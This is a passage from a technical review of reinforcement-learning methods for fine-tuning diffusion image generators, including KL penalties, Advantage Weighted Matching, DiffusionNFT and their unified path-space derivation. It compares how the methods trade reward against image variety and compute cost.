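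They explain that training cannot reduce the sampler's noise, because the developer fixes its size, but it can change which image each noise pattern leads to. When a few starting noises produce a correct image, the update shifts the paths from nearby noises towards that image. The success rate rises, but the images those nearby noises used to produce are lost. For skills such as counting, where Flow-GRPO mostly makes existing successes more frequent, the same change therefore raises accuracy and reduces variety.

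Indirect methods are safer in one respect. Choosing the best of 64 images cannot make any image more than 64 times as likely as it was in the base model, because the image still has to appear among the 64. An odd image that the base model generates once in a billion samples therefore stays below one in fifteen million, however inflated its reward score. Direct fine-tuning through the reward model's gradient has no such limit. The bound strictly covers only the selected images, not a model trained on them, and each further round of selection loosens it.

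Indirect training can also make a model worse. Lee and colleagues' weighted model lost some image quality, and RAFT got worse over three rounds in Xu and colleagues' replication. Ferbach and colleagues proved that repeating selection indefinitely without real data leads to a loss of variety. The first two results may have causes other than reward hacking, and nobody has compared filtering with direct tuning at the same reward to see which produces more hacking.

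### Stopping early or scaling back

The simplest remedy is to train less. Clark and colleagues trained on HPSv2, using PickScore as a rough check for reward hacking. They compared stopping early, adding a KL penalty, and training fully and then multiplying the LoRA weights by a number below 1, which gives a model between the base and the tuned one. Scaling the weights gave the best PickScore for a given HPSv2 score. It also takes only one training run, whereas each new KL penalty strength needs another. However, their KL penalty covered only the last denoising step, so it may have missed changes to the layout, and the comparison may understate how well a KL penalty can work.

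Scaling back the fine-tuning also removes part of what the model has learned. When Zhang and Liu reduced Flow-GRPO's LoRA weights to three-quarters strength, the share of images with correct positioning fell from 94% to 86%. At half strength it fell to 59%, compared with 16% for the base model.

### What a KL penalty prevents

Liang, Zhang and Yang found that a KL penalty mainly delays reward hacking. Runs with the penalty gained reward more slowly, but once they reached the same reward as runs without it, their images had much the same faults. They judged this by looking at the images and give no figures for it.

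The ideal solution of the penalised objective supports part of this finding. Suppose the scorer reports $r + e$, where $r$ is the correct reward and $e$ its error. The ideal model is then

$$p^*(x\mid c) \;\propto\; p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,\exp(r/\beta)\,\exp(e/\beta).$$

If the scorer overrates empty backgrounds by 0.5, they become too likely relative to equally good images, by a factor of 148 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 2.7 at $\beta = 0.5$. The penalty applies equally to scoring errors and real improvements, so it weakens the fault but does not remove it. In theory, the penalty keeps limiting the fault however long training continues.

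Flow-GRPO's released models suggest that the penalty does more than delay these problems. Zhang and Liu tested one model trained with the penalty and one trained without it, which drew correct images 91% and 92% of the time respectively. But the unpenalised model gave every image the same pale background and made nearly identical compositions from different starting noise. Its success rate fell by more than ten points on ten prompts, compared with one prompt for the penalised model. For "a white sandwich", the base model succeeded 28% of the time, the penalised model 84% and the unpenalised model 3%. The two models may have trained for different lengths of time, but their images differed greatly even though their overall success rates were nearly equal.

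The penalty slows learning, as He and colleagues show over 2,000 steps of training on GenEval. Their measure of variety is again the distance between images for the same prompt.

| Training on GenEval | GenEval | HPSv3 | ImageReward | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.63 | 9.70 | 0.83 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 0.73 | 15.6 |
| The same, without dividing by the spread of rewards | 0.94 | 6.91 | 0.79 | 15.9 |
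| The same, with a KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 0.97 | 21.7 |
| GARDO, without its variety term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 0.90 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 0.95 | 25.0 |

The third row shows the effect of a simple fix, which is to leave out the step where GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. When all the images score almost the same, this division makes tiny differences count as much as large ones. Leaving it out helped slightly. The KL penalty kept both HPSv3 and variety near or above the base model's level, but lowered the GenEval score by 13 points. A strong penalty can also make it harder for a model to learn something new. In a separate test on drawing ten objects, the base model succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 28% after training without a penalty and 9% after training with a strong one.

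GARDO applies the penalty only to the roughly 10% of images that the training reward ranks highest relative to their ranking by ImageReward and an aesthetic scorer. From time to time, it also replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the tuned model so that the penalty does not hold back progress. To preserve variety, it multiplies the advantage of each above-average image by that image's distance from the most similar image in the group. Below-average images get no such bonus, so the model is not rewarded for images that are merely unusual.

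GARDO reached the same GenEval score as unpenalised training with much less damage. ImageReward helped decide which images to penalise, so HPSv3 is the fairer test of quality. Its HPSv3 score remained below the base model's 9.70, so GARDO reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Its variety term worked better than Clark and colleagues' earlier attempts with DRaFT. In those attempts, randomly switching off up to 95% of the aesthetic scorer's units did not stop the collapse, and a bonus for differences between images lowered the aesthetic score and made the pictures too stylised.

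### Leaving the early steps to the base model

The early denoising steps fix an image's layout, so a tuned model that runs only the later steps can't give every image the same composition. Sorokin and colleagues tested this on models already trained with ordinary ReFL, letting the base model run the first 10 or 20 of 40 steps. ImageReFL leaves even more steps to the base model and also changes the training. The automatic scores help separate the effects of these two changes. Each table cell gives variety, then the ImageReward score, which no model was trained on.

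| Base model and trained scorer | ReFL | ReFL, later steps only | ImageReFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2.1 | 0.172 / 1.16 | 0.220 / 1.07 | 0.220 / 1.18 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore | 0.179 / 0.88 | 0.219 / 0.85 | 0.217 / 0.96 |
| SDXL, HPSv2.1 | 0.153 / 1.48 | 0.232 / 1.45 | 0.212 / 1.52 |
| SDXL, PickScore | 0.122 / 1.38 | 0.217 / 1.36 | 0.209 / 1.42 |

Using the base model for the early sampling steps raised variety by 22% to 77% and slightly lowered ImageReward. ImageReFL's changes to training added no further variety but more than made up for the drop in ImageReward. Sampling with both models requires a second set of weights, which is a burden for large models. If the base model places the wrong number of dogs in the early steps, the tuned model is also unlikely to correct it.

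Barceló and colleagues found a similar remedy for policy-gradient methods. They traced DDPO's collapse to the early, noisy steps and started training from partly noised images instead of pure noise, which preserved more variety at similar rewards. Backpropagating through fewer steps is not enough by itself, since even Clark and colleagues' one-step training can alter the layout through the weights that all denoising steps share.

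### Changing the reward

Adding a second reward can restore what the first one fails to measure. Liang, Zhang and Yang found that adding a preference score to GenEval brought back backgrounds and natural compositions. The added score only delayed hacking, so they still recommend stopping early. With GenEval, HPSv2.1 and CLIP as joint rewards, their model scored 0.92 on GenEval, compared with 0.98 when trained on GenEval alone. For GRPO the drop was larger, from 0.96 to 0.77. Part of the drop comes from less training on GenEval prompts, which made up only a third of the prompts in joint training. He and colleagues also found that text rendering improved much more slowly when ImageReward and an aesthetic score made up a fifth of the reward.

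Another approach adapts the scorer to the generator it is training. *HPSv3++* reports that as training proceeds, images for the same prompt become more alike and the typical spread of HPSv3's scores within a group of them shrinks from 1.07 to 0.82. Random errors then make up more of the difference between two scores. The new scorer takes two extra inputs: an estimate of the generator's ability, inferred from the image, and how far training has progressed. Its training data included unlabelled images from four generators, some of them at successive stages of reward training.

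With these inputs, the spread grows from 1.23 to 2.67 during training. This increase alone is weak evidence of a benefit, because the scorer is explicitly trained to widen the spread, and GRPO then divides it out. A wider spread helps only if the ranking is also more accurate.

The user study is more convincing. Twelve people compared images for 100 prompts from two versions of the generator Qwen-Image, trained identically except for the scorer, and preferred the *HPSv3++* version 77.5% of the time. The new scorer is also built on a newer vision-language model and was trained on about 191,000 human comparisons of Qwen-Image's own pictures, so the adaptation to training progress may explain only part of the gain. Participants judged prompt match and visual quality, not variety.

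## Is the difference in the loss, or in which images the model trains on?

The 2023 claim that indirect methods improve a generator only mildly rests on comparisons that changed several things at once. ReFL used the reward's gradient and also trained on fresh images. The reward-weighted models mostly trained on a fixed set, and their training had no way to push them away from bad images. RAFT drew new images between rounds but got worse with each round in the same comparison, so fresh images alone don't guarantee success.

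### A generator that draws a single number

A toy generator helps separate these causes. Suppose that each image is a single number $x$, that the base model draws it from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the reward is $r(x) = -(x-3)^2$. If we weight each draw by $\exp(r(x))$ and fit the model perfectly to the weighted draws, we get a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1/3. More training on the same weighted draws changes nothing, because the model already fits them.

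If the developer draws new numbers from the tuned model and weights those, the mean moves to 2.4 and the variance falls to 1/5. After $N$ rounds, they are

$$\text{mean} = \frac{6N}{2N+1}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{2N+1},$$

so the model closes in on a single point at 3. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, prove the general version for repeated weighting, which matches what Ferbach and colleagues found for repeated selection.

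Direct training gives the same result. Suppose the model draws $x = m + sz$, where $z$ is standard normal noise and training adjusts $m$ and $s$. The average reward is $-(m-3)^2 - s^2$, so following its gradient moves $m$ towards 3 and $s$ towards 0. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, both kinds of training instead end at a mean of $6/(2+\beta)$ and a variance of $\beta/(2+\beta)$. This matches one round of weighting when $\beta = 1$ and two rounds when $\beta = 1/2$.

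In this example, the choice of loss doesn't change the final result of unlimited training, but it does change the models along the way. After one round of weighting, the average reward is −1.33 and the variance is 0.33. When gradient ascent with equal step sizes for $m$ and $s$ reaches the same average reward, the variance is only 0.13. The weighted model keeps more variety because it is the closest to the base model in KL divergence among all distributions with that average reward.

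A developer could also try to skip the extra rounds by weighting the original draws more steeply, since weights of $\exp(Nr)$ lead to exactly the same distribution as $N$ rounds with $\exp(r)$. But the base model draws a number above 3 only about once in 740 attempts. The table shows roughly how many equally weighted draws a set of 1,000 is worth, using the same measure as for the four weighted images earlier.

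| Target | Steeper weights on the base model's draws | New draws before every round (value in the last round) |
|---|---|---|
| Result of 1 round | 68 | 68 |
| Result of 2 rounds | 24 | 650 |
| Result of 10 rounds | 5 | 990 |

A fixed set of images therefore contains too few useful examples for a large change, even when the loss is correct. The shortage is usually far worse in thousands of dimensions than in one. This is a good reason, unrelated to the reward's gradient, to expect only mild gains from the weighted methods of early 2023.

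### What fresh images leave unsolved

Fan, Shen and colleagues tested repeated weighting on a small generator of handwritten digits, with a reward for even numbers, and the generator quickly came close to the maximum reward. Steeper weights reduced the variety of the digits, as the theory predicts. On Stable Diffusion 3 with a CLIP reward, their method and two others that retrain on new images each produced nearly identical pictures. To prevent this, they added a penalty of $\lVert v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$, the squared difference between the velocities of the tuned and original models. They proved that it limits the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far images would have to move to turn one model's distribution into the other's. With the penalty, the pictures varied again. The evidence on Stable Diffusion 3 is mainly sample images, with no human vote.

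Repeated weighting can therefore change a model a great deal, but it still seems to be a weaker training signal than a policy gradient. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Flow-GRPO beat reward weighting even when both trained on new images. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *DiffusionNFT* that training only on the good images in each new batch made the model collapse. Both results suggest that the model also needs to learn from its bad images.

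### Advantage Weighted Matching

The simplest way to use bad images is to let the weight fall below zero. Advantage Weighted Matching (AWM) generates 24 images for a prompt with the current model and computes each one's advantage $A$. It then adds fresh noise to each finished image, as in ordinary training, and minimises

$$A\,\lVert v_\theta(z_t,t,c) - u\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert v_\theta(z_t,t,c) - v_{\text{ref}}(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2, \qquad u = \epsilon - z_0.$$

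The first term is the flow-matching loss multiplied by the advantage. It moves the predicted velocity towards an image's velocity $u$ when the image's advantage is positive, and away from $u$ when the advantage is negative. The second term keeps the prediction close to that of a reference model.

*Advantage Weighted Matching* (AWM) explains why its method should learn faster than DDPO and Flow-GRPO. Those methods raise the probability of a denoising step, which the paper proves is equivalent to ordinary denoising training with a noisy target. The network learns to predict the direction from one latent to the next, slightly cleaner one, which contains random noise from the sampler. AWM trains it to predict the direction to the finished image instead. The two targets have the same average, but the noisy one varies more.

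The extra variance is large when steps are small. At a noise level of 0.5, the paper's formula gives 8.1 for each number in the latent if the next level is 0.45, and 48 if it is 0.49. The variance of the clean target is at most 4 on average. In a separate test without rewards, small generators trained from scratch on the noisy target produced consistently worse images than those trained on the clean target for the same amount of training.

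On fine-tuning, the paper reports the following scores on the reward used for training, with the GPU hours needed to reach them.

| Generator and reward | Flow-GRPO | AWM | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text rendering | 0.89 in 416 hours | 0.92 in 22 hours | 19 times |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 23.01 in 956 hours | 23.11 in 28 hours | 35 times |
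| FLUX, text rendering | 0.95 in 344 hours | 0.95 in 40 hours | 8.5 times |
| FLUX, PickScore | 23.08 in 339 hours | 23.08 in 50 hours | 6.8 times |

On GenEval, AWM reached a final score of 0.985, compared with 0.95 for Flow-GRPO. The paper reports the speed-up on this benchmark as 16.5 times in its results but 8 times in a figure caption. AWM also reached a higher PickScore, 24.03 after 992 hours, with a similar amount of computing.

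Differences other than the loss also contribute to these numbers. AWM trains without classifier-free guidance, which avoids a second network call at every sampling step, and it uses a more advanced sampler with 14 steps. In an ablation that is more informative about the loss, images from a deterministic sampler and from a random one led to very similar rewards, so AWM doesn't depend on the random exploration that Flow-GRPO needs at every step.

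### DiffusionNFT

Negative weights can leave a loss without a minimum, as in the earlier example with one good and one bad image. AWM's second term helps prevent this, and AWM takes only one small step on each batch anyway.

DiffusionNFT builds the protection into the loss. First it converts each reward into a number $r$ between 0 and 1. An average image for the prompt gets 0.5, and better images get more. It then defines two mixtures of the model in training, $v_\theta$, and the model that generated the images, $v_{\text{old}}$:

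$$v^+ = (1-b)\,v_{\text{old}} + b\,v_\theta, \qquad v^- = (1+b)\,v_{\text{old}} - b\,v_\theta.$$

If $v_\theta$ moves in some direction from the old model, $v^+$ moves the same way and $v^-$ the opposite way. The loss asks the first mixture to fit good images and the second to fit bad ones:

$$r\,\lVert v^+ - u\rVert^2 + (1-r)\,\lVert v^- - u\rVert^2.$$

Both coefficients are non-negative, so the loss can't fall without limit, but fitting a bad image with $v^-$ still pushes $v_\theta$ away from it. In the earlier example, the correct prediction was 0 for the good image and 1 for the bad one. If the old model predicts 0.5, the best new prediction is $0.5 - 0.5/b$. This equals the good image's value of 0 when $b = 1$ and goes past that value to −0.5 when $b = 0.5$.

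*MeanFlowNFT* (2026), which extends DiffusionNFT to another kind of generator, draws a similar contrast with filtering. Filtering aims to match the distribution of good images, whereas DiffusionNFT uses both good and bad images to find a direction of improvement and can move the model beyond that distribution.

Zheng and colleagues report that DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO on four tasks. The most striking result was on GenEval, where DiffusionNFT raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 steps to reach 0.95. The starting score is low because the model was sampled without guidance. With guidance it scores 0.63 before any tuning, so part of the gain replaces what guidance would have provided. The final score is still far above 0.63, and the tuned model no longer needs the second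 network call that guidance requires.

Both methods use the reward only as a weight on a denoising loss, which makes them indirect methods as the 2023 comparison defined the term. Their results contradict the view that indirect methods can improve a model only mildly, at least on tasks where a rule can check the output.

### The same regression with different anchors

Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, show how closely the two losses are related. Their own loss, reward-based velocity matching, has the general form

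$$A\,\lVert v_\theta - u\rVert^2 + \lambda(A)\,\lVert v_\theta - v_{\text{anchor}}\rVert^2.$$

A constant $\lambda$ gives AWM's update when the model trains on its own current images. Setting $A = 2r-1$ and $\lambda(A) = b - A$ gives DiffusionNFT's loss, up to constants. The coefficients of the two squares then add up to $b$, so DiffusionNFT has a minimum even at a latent that could only have come from a bad image. A third method, Reinforce Adjoint Matching, gives the same update as $\lambda = 1$ with the original model as the anchor, although it was derived from control theory.

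Choi and colleagues argue that this loss can be justified without estimating an image's probability, because diffusion models already work with velocities. When they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text, with three preference and prompt-match scores added to the reward, text accuracy reached 0.95, compared with the 0.92 they list for Flow-GRPO and 0.93 for DiffusionNFT. On an aesthetic score not used in training, their model scored 5.56, Flow-GRPO 5.32 and DiffusionNFT 5.17.

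Those baseline figures come from an earlier paper, which lists a text accuracy of 0.80 for AWM. AWM's own paper reports 0.96 on the same generator. This gap is larger than the gap between any two of the other methods in the list, which shows how much the results depend on the set-up, since the runs differed in more than the loss.

The choice of reference model also determines whether the developer has to stop training to avoid collapse. In the one-number example, a penalty with $\beta = 1$ holds the mean at 2 as long as the reference is the base model. Each time the developer makes the tuned model the new reference and trains again, the mean moves further, first to 2.4 and then to 2.57, exactly as in repeated weighting without a penalty. A moving reference slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it. AWM's reference is a moving average of recent models, and DiffusionNFT regularly updates its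 old model.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, identify this drift as a source of reward hacking. Like DPO, their loss expresses the reward through the ratio of the ideal model to the reference, plus an unknown constant for the prompt. They estimate the logarithm of that ratio, times $\beta$, from denoising errors:

$$R_\theta(x) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\big[\lVert v_\theta - u\rVert^2 - \lVert v_{\text{ref}} - u\rVert^2\big].$$

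Subtracting the group's average from both the rewards and these estimates removes the unknown constant. The loss is the squared difference between what remains:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[\big(r_i - \bar r\big) - \big(R_\theta(x_i) - \bar R_\theta\big)\Big]^2.$$

The averages can give extra weight to high-reward images. Unlike a plain advantage weight, this loss sets a target for the gap between each pair of images. If two images differ by 2 in reward and $\beta = 1$, the target ratio of the better image's probability to the other's is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the ratio under the reference model. Once the model reaches that target, the pair has no further effect.

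The reference in this formula still changes during training, so Zhu and colleagues add a second penalty with a fixed reference, the original model with guidance switched on. They vary this penalty's strength with the reward so that the model can learn quickly at first and is restrained later. They report competitive GenEval and text-rendering results, with less reward hacking according to preference scores that they did not train on.

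### One objective behind policy gradients and weighted losses

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, go further and derive Flow-GRPO, AWM and DiffusionNFT from a single objective. (This is a different group from the one behind ImageReward.) The argument follows the whole path from noise to image:

1. The aim is the usual KL-penalised reward, but the distributions are now over whole sampling paths.
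2. With infinitely small steps, a single path has no usable probability. But if two models add the same amount of random noise, the ratio of the probabilities they give to a path does have a formula. The trainer can therefore sample paths from the old model and use the ratio to correct for the difference.
3. If the new model stays close to the old one, the ratio is close to 1. The policy gradient then reduces to two terms. One multiplies the advantage by the noise that the sampler added, as Flow-GRPO does. The other is quadratic in the change of velocity, $\Delta = v_\theta - v_{\text{old}}$.
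4. Let $V_t(z_t)$ be the average advantage of the images that the old model would produce from the latent $z_t$. On average, the advantage times the noise equals the slope of $V_t$, apart from a known factor. Replacing the noise term with this slope leaves the expected gradient unchanged and removes much of its randomness.
5. The finished image offers another way to estimate the slope. For a finished latent $z_0$ and the old model's one-step guess $\hat z_0$, the estimate is $\frac{1-t}{t^2}\,A\,(z_0 - \hat z_0)$. It points from the guess towards a good image and away from a bad one.

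A loss of the following form then covers all the methods, where $\hat g$ is the estimated slope and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights that may depend on the noise level:

$$w_1\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 + w_2\,\Delta\cdot\hat g.$$

The sampler subtracts the velocity, so moving the velocity against the slope moves the latent towards higher rewards. Expanding AWM's weighted square gives $A\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 - 2A\,\Delta\cdot(u - v_{\text{old}})$ plus a constant. This fits the template because $u - v_{\text{old}} = (\hat z_0 - z_0)/t$. DiffusionNFT has the same second term up to a constant factor, but the coefficient of its first term doesn't depend on the advantage. Flow-GRPO also fits the template, with $\hat g$ estimated from the sampler's noise.

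At the start of an update, $\Delta$ is zero and the quadratic term has no gradient, which leaves only the estimated slope and its weight. On this account, Flow-GRPO and the weighted losses follow the same direction on average, and the weighted losses learn faster because their estimates are less noisy.

The derivation assumes that updates are small enough to keep the path ratio near 1, which is difficult in high dimensions. In an illustration with 2,048 dimensions, the logarithm of the ratio settles near −0.01 per dimension, so a typical ratio is about one in a billion, even though the average is exactly 1. Step 5 also requires the sampler to add exactly as much noise as would reverse the noising process, and the old model to predict the average velocity correctly. DiffusionNFT generates its images with a deterministic sampler, so its match depends on how well the model fits.

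### Is lower variance enough?

Xu, Zhang and colleagues measured the variance of both estimates on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with PickScore as the reward and 128 sampling paths for each of four prompts. The noise-based estimate had 13.8 times the variance of the one based on the finished image. Systematic error made up less than 2% of the total squared error, so random variation was the main source of error.

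Reducing variance was not enough to speed up learning. The team compared three losses: the noise-based loss, the finished-image loss with the weights from the derivation, and the finished-image loss with AWM's weights. Training with the second became unstable and eventually failed. Only the third led to much faster learning than the noise-based loss. The paper's abstract attributes the gap between the two families to variance reduction, but its experiment shows that the weighting across noise levels is just as necessary.

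The size of the updates may explain why. In Flow-GRPO, the factor that multiplies the advantage is proportional to $\sqrt{(1-t)/t}$, so it is about ten times as large at a noise level of $t = 0.01$ as at $t = 0.5$. AWM and DiffusionNFT keep this factor bounded, and so does GRPO-Guard, a variant of Flow-GRPO that also outperforms the original. Xu, Zhang and colleagues turn this observation into a rule for choosing weights.

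They also propose a better estimate of the slope. AWM and DiffusionNFT use one finished image for each noisy latent. The new method averages over all 24 images in the group, giving more weight to those that could plausibly have led to that latent. The exact version of this average cut the variance by another 67.5%. But its weights change abruptly from one noise level to the next, so for training they chose a smoother average, which is slightly biased and less precise.

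An ablation again separates the effect of the estimate from that of the weights. DiffusionNFT without its stabilising penalty failed after 60 GPU hours. Switching to the new estimate made it more stable but lowered its performance. With the new weights as well, it reached a PickScore of 23.52 after 60 hours, compared with 23.38 for standard DiffusionNFT after 160 hours. Over three random seeds, the version with both changes scored 23.56 at 72 hours and the standard version scored 23.22, a gap more than ten times the variation between runs.

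For text rendering, the full method learned twice as fast as AWM and three times as fast as DiffusionNFT. On GenEval and PickScore, it performed about the same as both. On the larger model Qwen-Image, with HPSv3 as the reward, it converged four times as fast as DiffusionNFT.

People did not rank the methods in order of training speed. Eight evaluators compared images for 30 prompts without knowing which method had made each one. They chose the new method 51.4% of the time, GRPO-Guard 29.4% and DiffusionNFT 19.2%. The study is small, but it doesn't support the idea that a less noisy loss by itself produces better-looking images, since GRPO-Guard uses the noisier estimate and still beat DiffusionNFT.

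### What the reward's gradient would add

The path-space framework leaves out ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues treat as using a different kind of feedback. Every method in the framework receives one number per image, so it has to infer the slope of $V_t$ by comparing images with different rewards.

A simple case shows how much information this loses. Suppose the reward is linear in a latent of $d$ numbers, and the trainer estimates its slope by multiplying each reward by the standard Gaussian noise in that latent. With $n$ samples, the average squared error is $(d+1)/n$ times the squared length of the slope. A Stable Diffusion 3.5 latent has 65,536 numbers at 512 by 512 pixels, so the trainer needs about 65,500 samples to bring the error down to the size of the slope. The reward's gradient gives the exact slope from one sample. The gap is smaller in real training,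 because all images and noise levels share the same weights and an update only needs a useful direction for those weights.

The gradient can also estimate the quantity that the template leaves open. With the sampler's random noise held fixed and a differentiable reward, the slope of the value is

$$\nabla V_t(z_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_t}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{z_0} r \;\Big|\; z_t\right].$$

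The first factor is the long product of matrices that makes backpropagation through many steps unstable. Adjoint Matching, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues discuss as related work, fits the generator to this kind of slope with a regression loss, but requires a backward pass along the sampling path. Seen this way, direct training and the newer weighted losses are two ways to follow the same slope. Direct methods compute it from the scorer's derivative, at the risk of exploding terms, while the weighted losses estimate it from differences between scored images, with more random error.

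The closest test of that one difference is still the ablation in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization*, where switching to the true gradient hardly changed the final scores.

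## Cost, usable rewards, and what developers of image models choose

When two methods reach similar scores, a developer can pick the one that needs less computation or the one that works with the available reward. The computation needed for an update depends mainly on how often the generator runs and how many of those runs need a backward pass, which calculates how each weight affected the result. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward run, and it needs the run's intermediate values (its activations) in memory.

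The table counts runs of the generator for one image with 50 denoising steps. It leaves out classifier-free guidance, which would double most of the numbers, and any extra runs of a reference model.

| Method | Runs without a backward pass | Runs with a backward pass | Backward pass through decoder and reward model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering or weighting a fixed set | 50 per candidate image, once | 1 per training step | No |
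| ReFL, stopping within the last 20 steps | 30 to 49 | 1 | Yes |
| DRaFT-1 | 49 | 1 | Yes |
| DRaFT-LV | 49 | 3 | Yes, three times |
| DRaFT through all steps | 0, or 50 with gradient checkpointing | 50 | Yes |
| DDPO | 50 | 50 | No |
| AWM, DiffusionNFT | 50 | 1 per noise level trained | No |

DDPO needs many backward passes but not necessarily much memory. Its objective is a sum over denoising steps and the saved latents are fixed, so training can handle one step at a time, discarding each step's activations before starting the next. A direct method must backpropagate from the score through the reward model and the decoder to the generator's weights.

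### The 200-fold speed-up

Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT maximised an aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. Their plot measures speed by the number of images scored, not by hours. DDPO needed 50,000 images, so a 200-fold reduction would mean about 250 for DRaFT. The reduction in computation may be even larger because, by the table's figures, DDPO does the equivalent of about 200 forward runs per image and DRaFT-1 about 52, not counting the decoder and the scorer.

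However, the task was unusually easy. It had 45 prompts, each just the name of a common animal, and the score depended only on the image, not the prompt. A single change of style could therefore raise the score for every prompt. Small runs like this took about 1.5 hours on four of Google's TPU v4 chips. Training on human preference scores with a large set of prompts took about eight hours on 16 chips, or 21 times as many chip-hours.

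Clark and colleagues also found DRaFT-LV about twice as fast as their own implementation of ReFL. This comparison is more closely matched, because both methods use the reward's gradient and were trained with the same settings.

The 200-fold figure is a poor guide to today's policy gradient methods, which learn much faster than DDPO. On FLUX, SRPO's run took 5.3 GPU hours, while Flow-GRPO took 339 to reach its reported PickScore. The runs had different rewards and stopping points, so the ratio of their times isn't a measure of speed-up, but they suggest that direct tuning can still take much less compute.

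### Most of the work is making images

Online methods without a reward gradient learn by comparing images, so they benefit from large groups. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FP4 Explore, BF16 Train*, found that generating the candidates then becomes the bottleneck, even though the trainer discards most of them. Their method, Sol-RL, makes the candidates cheaply:

1. Generate 96 rough images per prompt in six steps each, using 4-bit numbers.
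2. Score them and keep the starting noise of the best 12 and the worst 12.
3. Generate those 24 images again in ten steps with 16-bit numbers, and train on them with DiffusionNFT.

This works because an image's starting noise largely determines its layout, so the rough versions rank in nearly the same order as the full ones. But the rough images make bad training data. Losses such as DiffusionNFT's use training images as targets, so the generator would learn the rough images' flaws.

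Generating all 96 images in ten 16-bit steps each would take 960 model runs. Sol-RL makes 576 runs in 4-bit and 240 in 16-bit. If 4-bit runs are four times as fast, these take as long as 384 16-bit runs, which makes Sol-RL 2.5 times as fast. Li, Chen and colleagues measured a speedup of up to 2.4 times.

They also compared five methods on FLUX.1, giving each the same number of GPU hours. The average ImageReward score rose from 0.46 to 1.49 with DanceGRPO, 1.53 with Flow-GRPO, 1.67 with either AWM or DiffusionNFT, and 1.76 with Sol-RL. Each method trained the model on the same score used to test it. Sol-RL scored higher than plain DiffusionNFT because it adds a filter, one of the oldest indirect techniques, to an online loss.

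### Reward models that read latents

In direct tuning, the scorer can run out of memory before the generator does. Ding, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DOLLAR*, measured this on a video generator, where the scorer has to process many frames at once. HPSv2 and PickScore, with 632 million parameters each, needed about 6 gigabytes to score one video but more than 90 to pass a gradient back. The team's 80-gigabyte graphics processors could not hold that much, so they could not test ReFL or DRaFT as baselines.

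Ding and colleagues instead train a small network $r_\psi$ to predict the score directly from the latent:

$$L(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\big(r(\mathcal{D}(z)) - r_\psi(z)\big)^2\Big].$$

The original scorer $r$ and the decoder $\mathcal{D}$ only have to run forward, to compute the target. The generator's gradient comes from $r_\psi$. The version of $r_\psi$ that also takes the prompt as input has 763,009 parameters and needs 26 megabytes for its backward pass. The original reward doesn't have to be differentiable, because the trainer never differentiates it.

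In a human evaluation, 57.3% preferred videos from this method to those from DDPO with the same reward. The latent scorer had an advantage in this comparison because memory limits restricted DDPO to training only two of the four sampling steps.

The weakness is that the generator follows the gradient of an imitation of the original scorer. A network with fewer than a million parameters can't reproduce everything that a scorer 800 times its size has learned, so the generator may find images that the imitation scores highly but the original doesn't. Ding and colleagues reduce this risk by updating the latent scorer on the generator's newest output throughout training. But an accurate imitation also reproduces the original's faults. When Ding and colleagues trained on narrow rewards such as file size or the amount of motion, the reward rose but overall quality could fall.

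Memory has become a bigger problem as reward models have grown. For *Seedream 3.0*, ByteDance replaced a CLIP scorer with vision-language models and scaled them from 1 billion to more than 20 billion parameters, according to its *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025). The larger models predicted preferences better. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone of a 20-billion-parameter scorer take up 40 gigabytes.

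### Rewards without a slope

Direct tuning needs a differentiable reward, so it can't use a program that counts the dogs in an image. Small pixel changes usually leave the count the same, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives no information about which pixels to change. A check that compares recognised text with the requested words has the same problem. Filtering, reward weighting and policy gradients can still use both kinds of reward.

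Clark and colleagues argue that this limitation matters less than it seems, because developers can often approximate a reward with a differentiable one. To make images that compress well, they rewrote JPEG compression in differentiable form, fixed the compression ratio, and rewarded how closely the decompressed image matched the original instead of rewarding small file size. To add or remove objects, they used a detector's confidence scores as the reward. Training the model to lower the detector's confidence in "person" removed the people from pictures of a farmers' market, and training it to raise the confidence in "strawberry" put more strawberries in a fruit bowl.

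Replacing a count with a smooth score can change the task. If a detector's confidence scores add up to 3, the picture may contain three clear dogs or six shapes that are each half recognisable as a dog. A counting program that ignores uncertain detections would distinguish these pictures. A smooth score may therefore work for adding or removing objects but still be a poor reward for getting an exact number right.

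### Learning from about 500 clicks

A person's judgement has no gradient either, and it is expensive. D3PO needed 5,000 judgements to reduce deformed hands. Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *HERO*, get more from each judgement by turning a few labels into a continuous reward. In each round:

1. The generator makes a batch of images for a prompt. A person marks the good ones and picks the best.
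2. A small network learns to place the latents of good images closer to the best one than those of bad images.
3. Each image's reward is its similarity to the best image in this learned space, and DDPO updates the generator with these rewards.
4. The next batch starts from noise close to the noise that produced the good images, with half of it, on average, close to the best image's.

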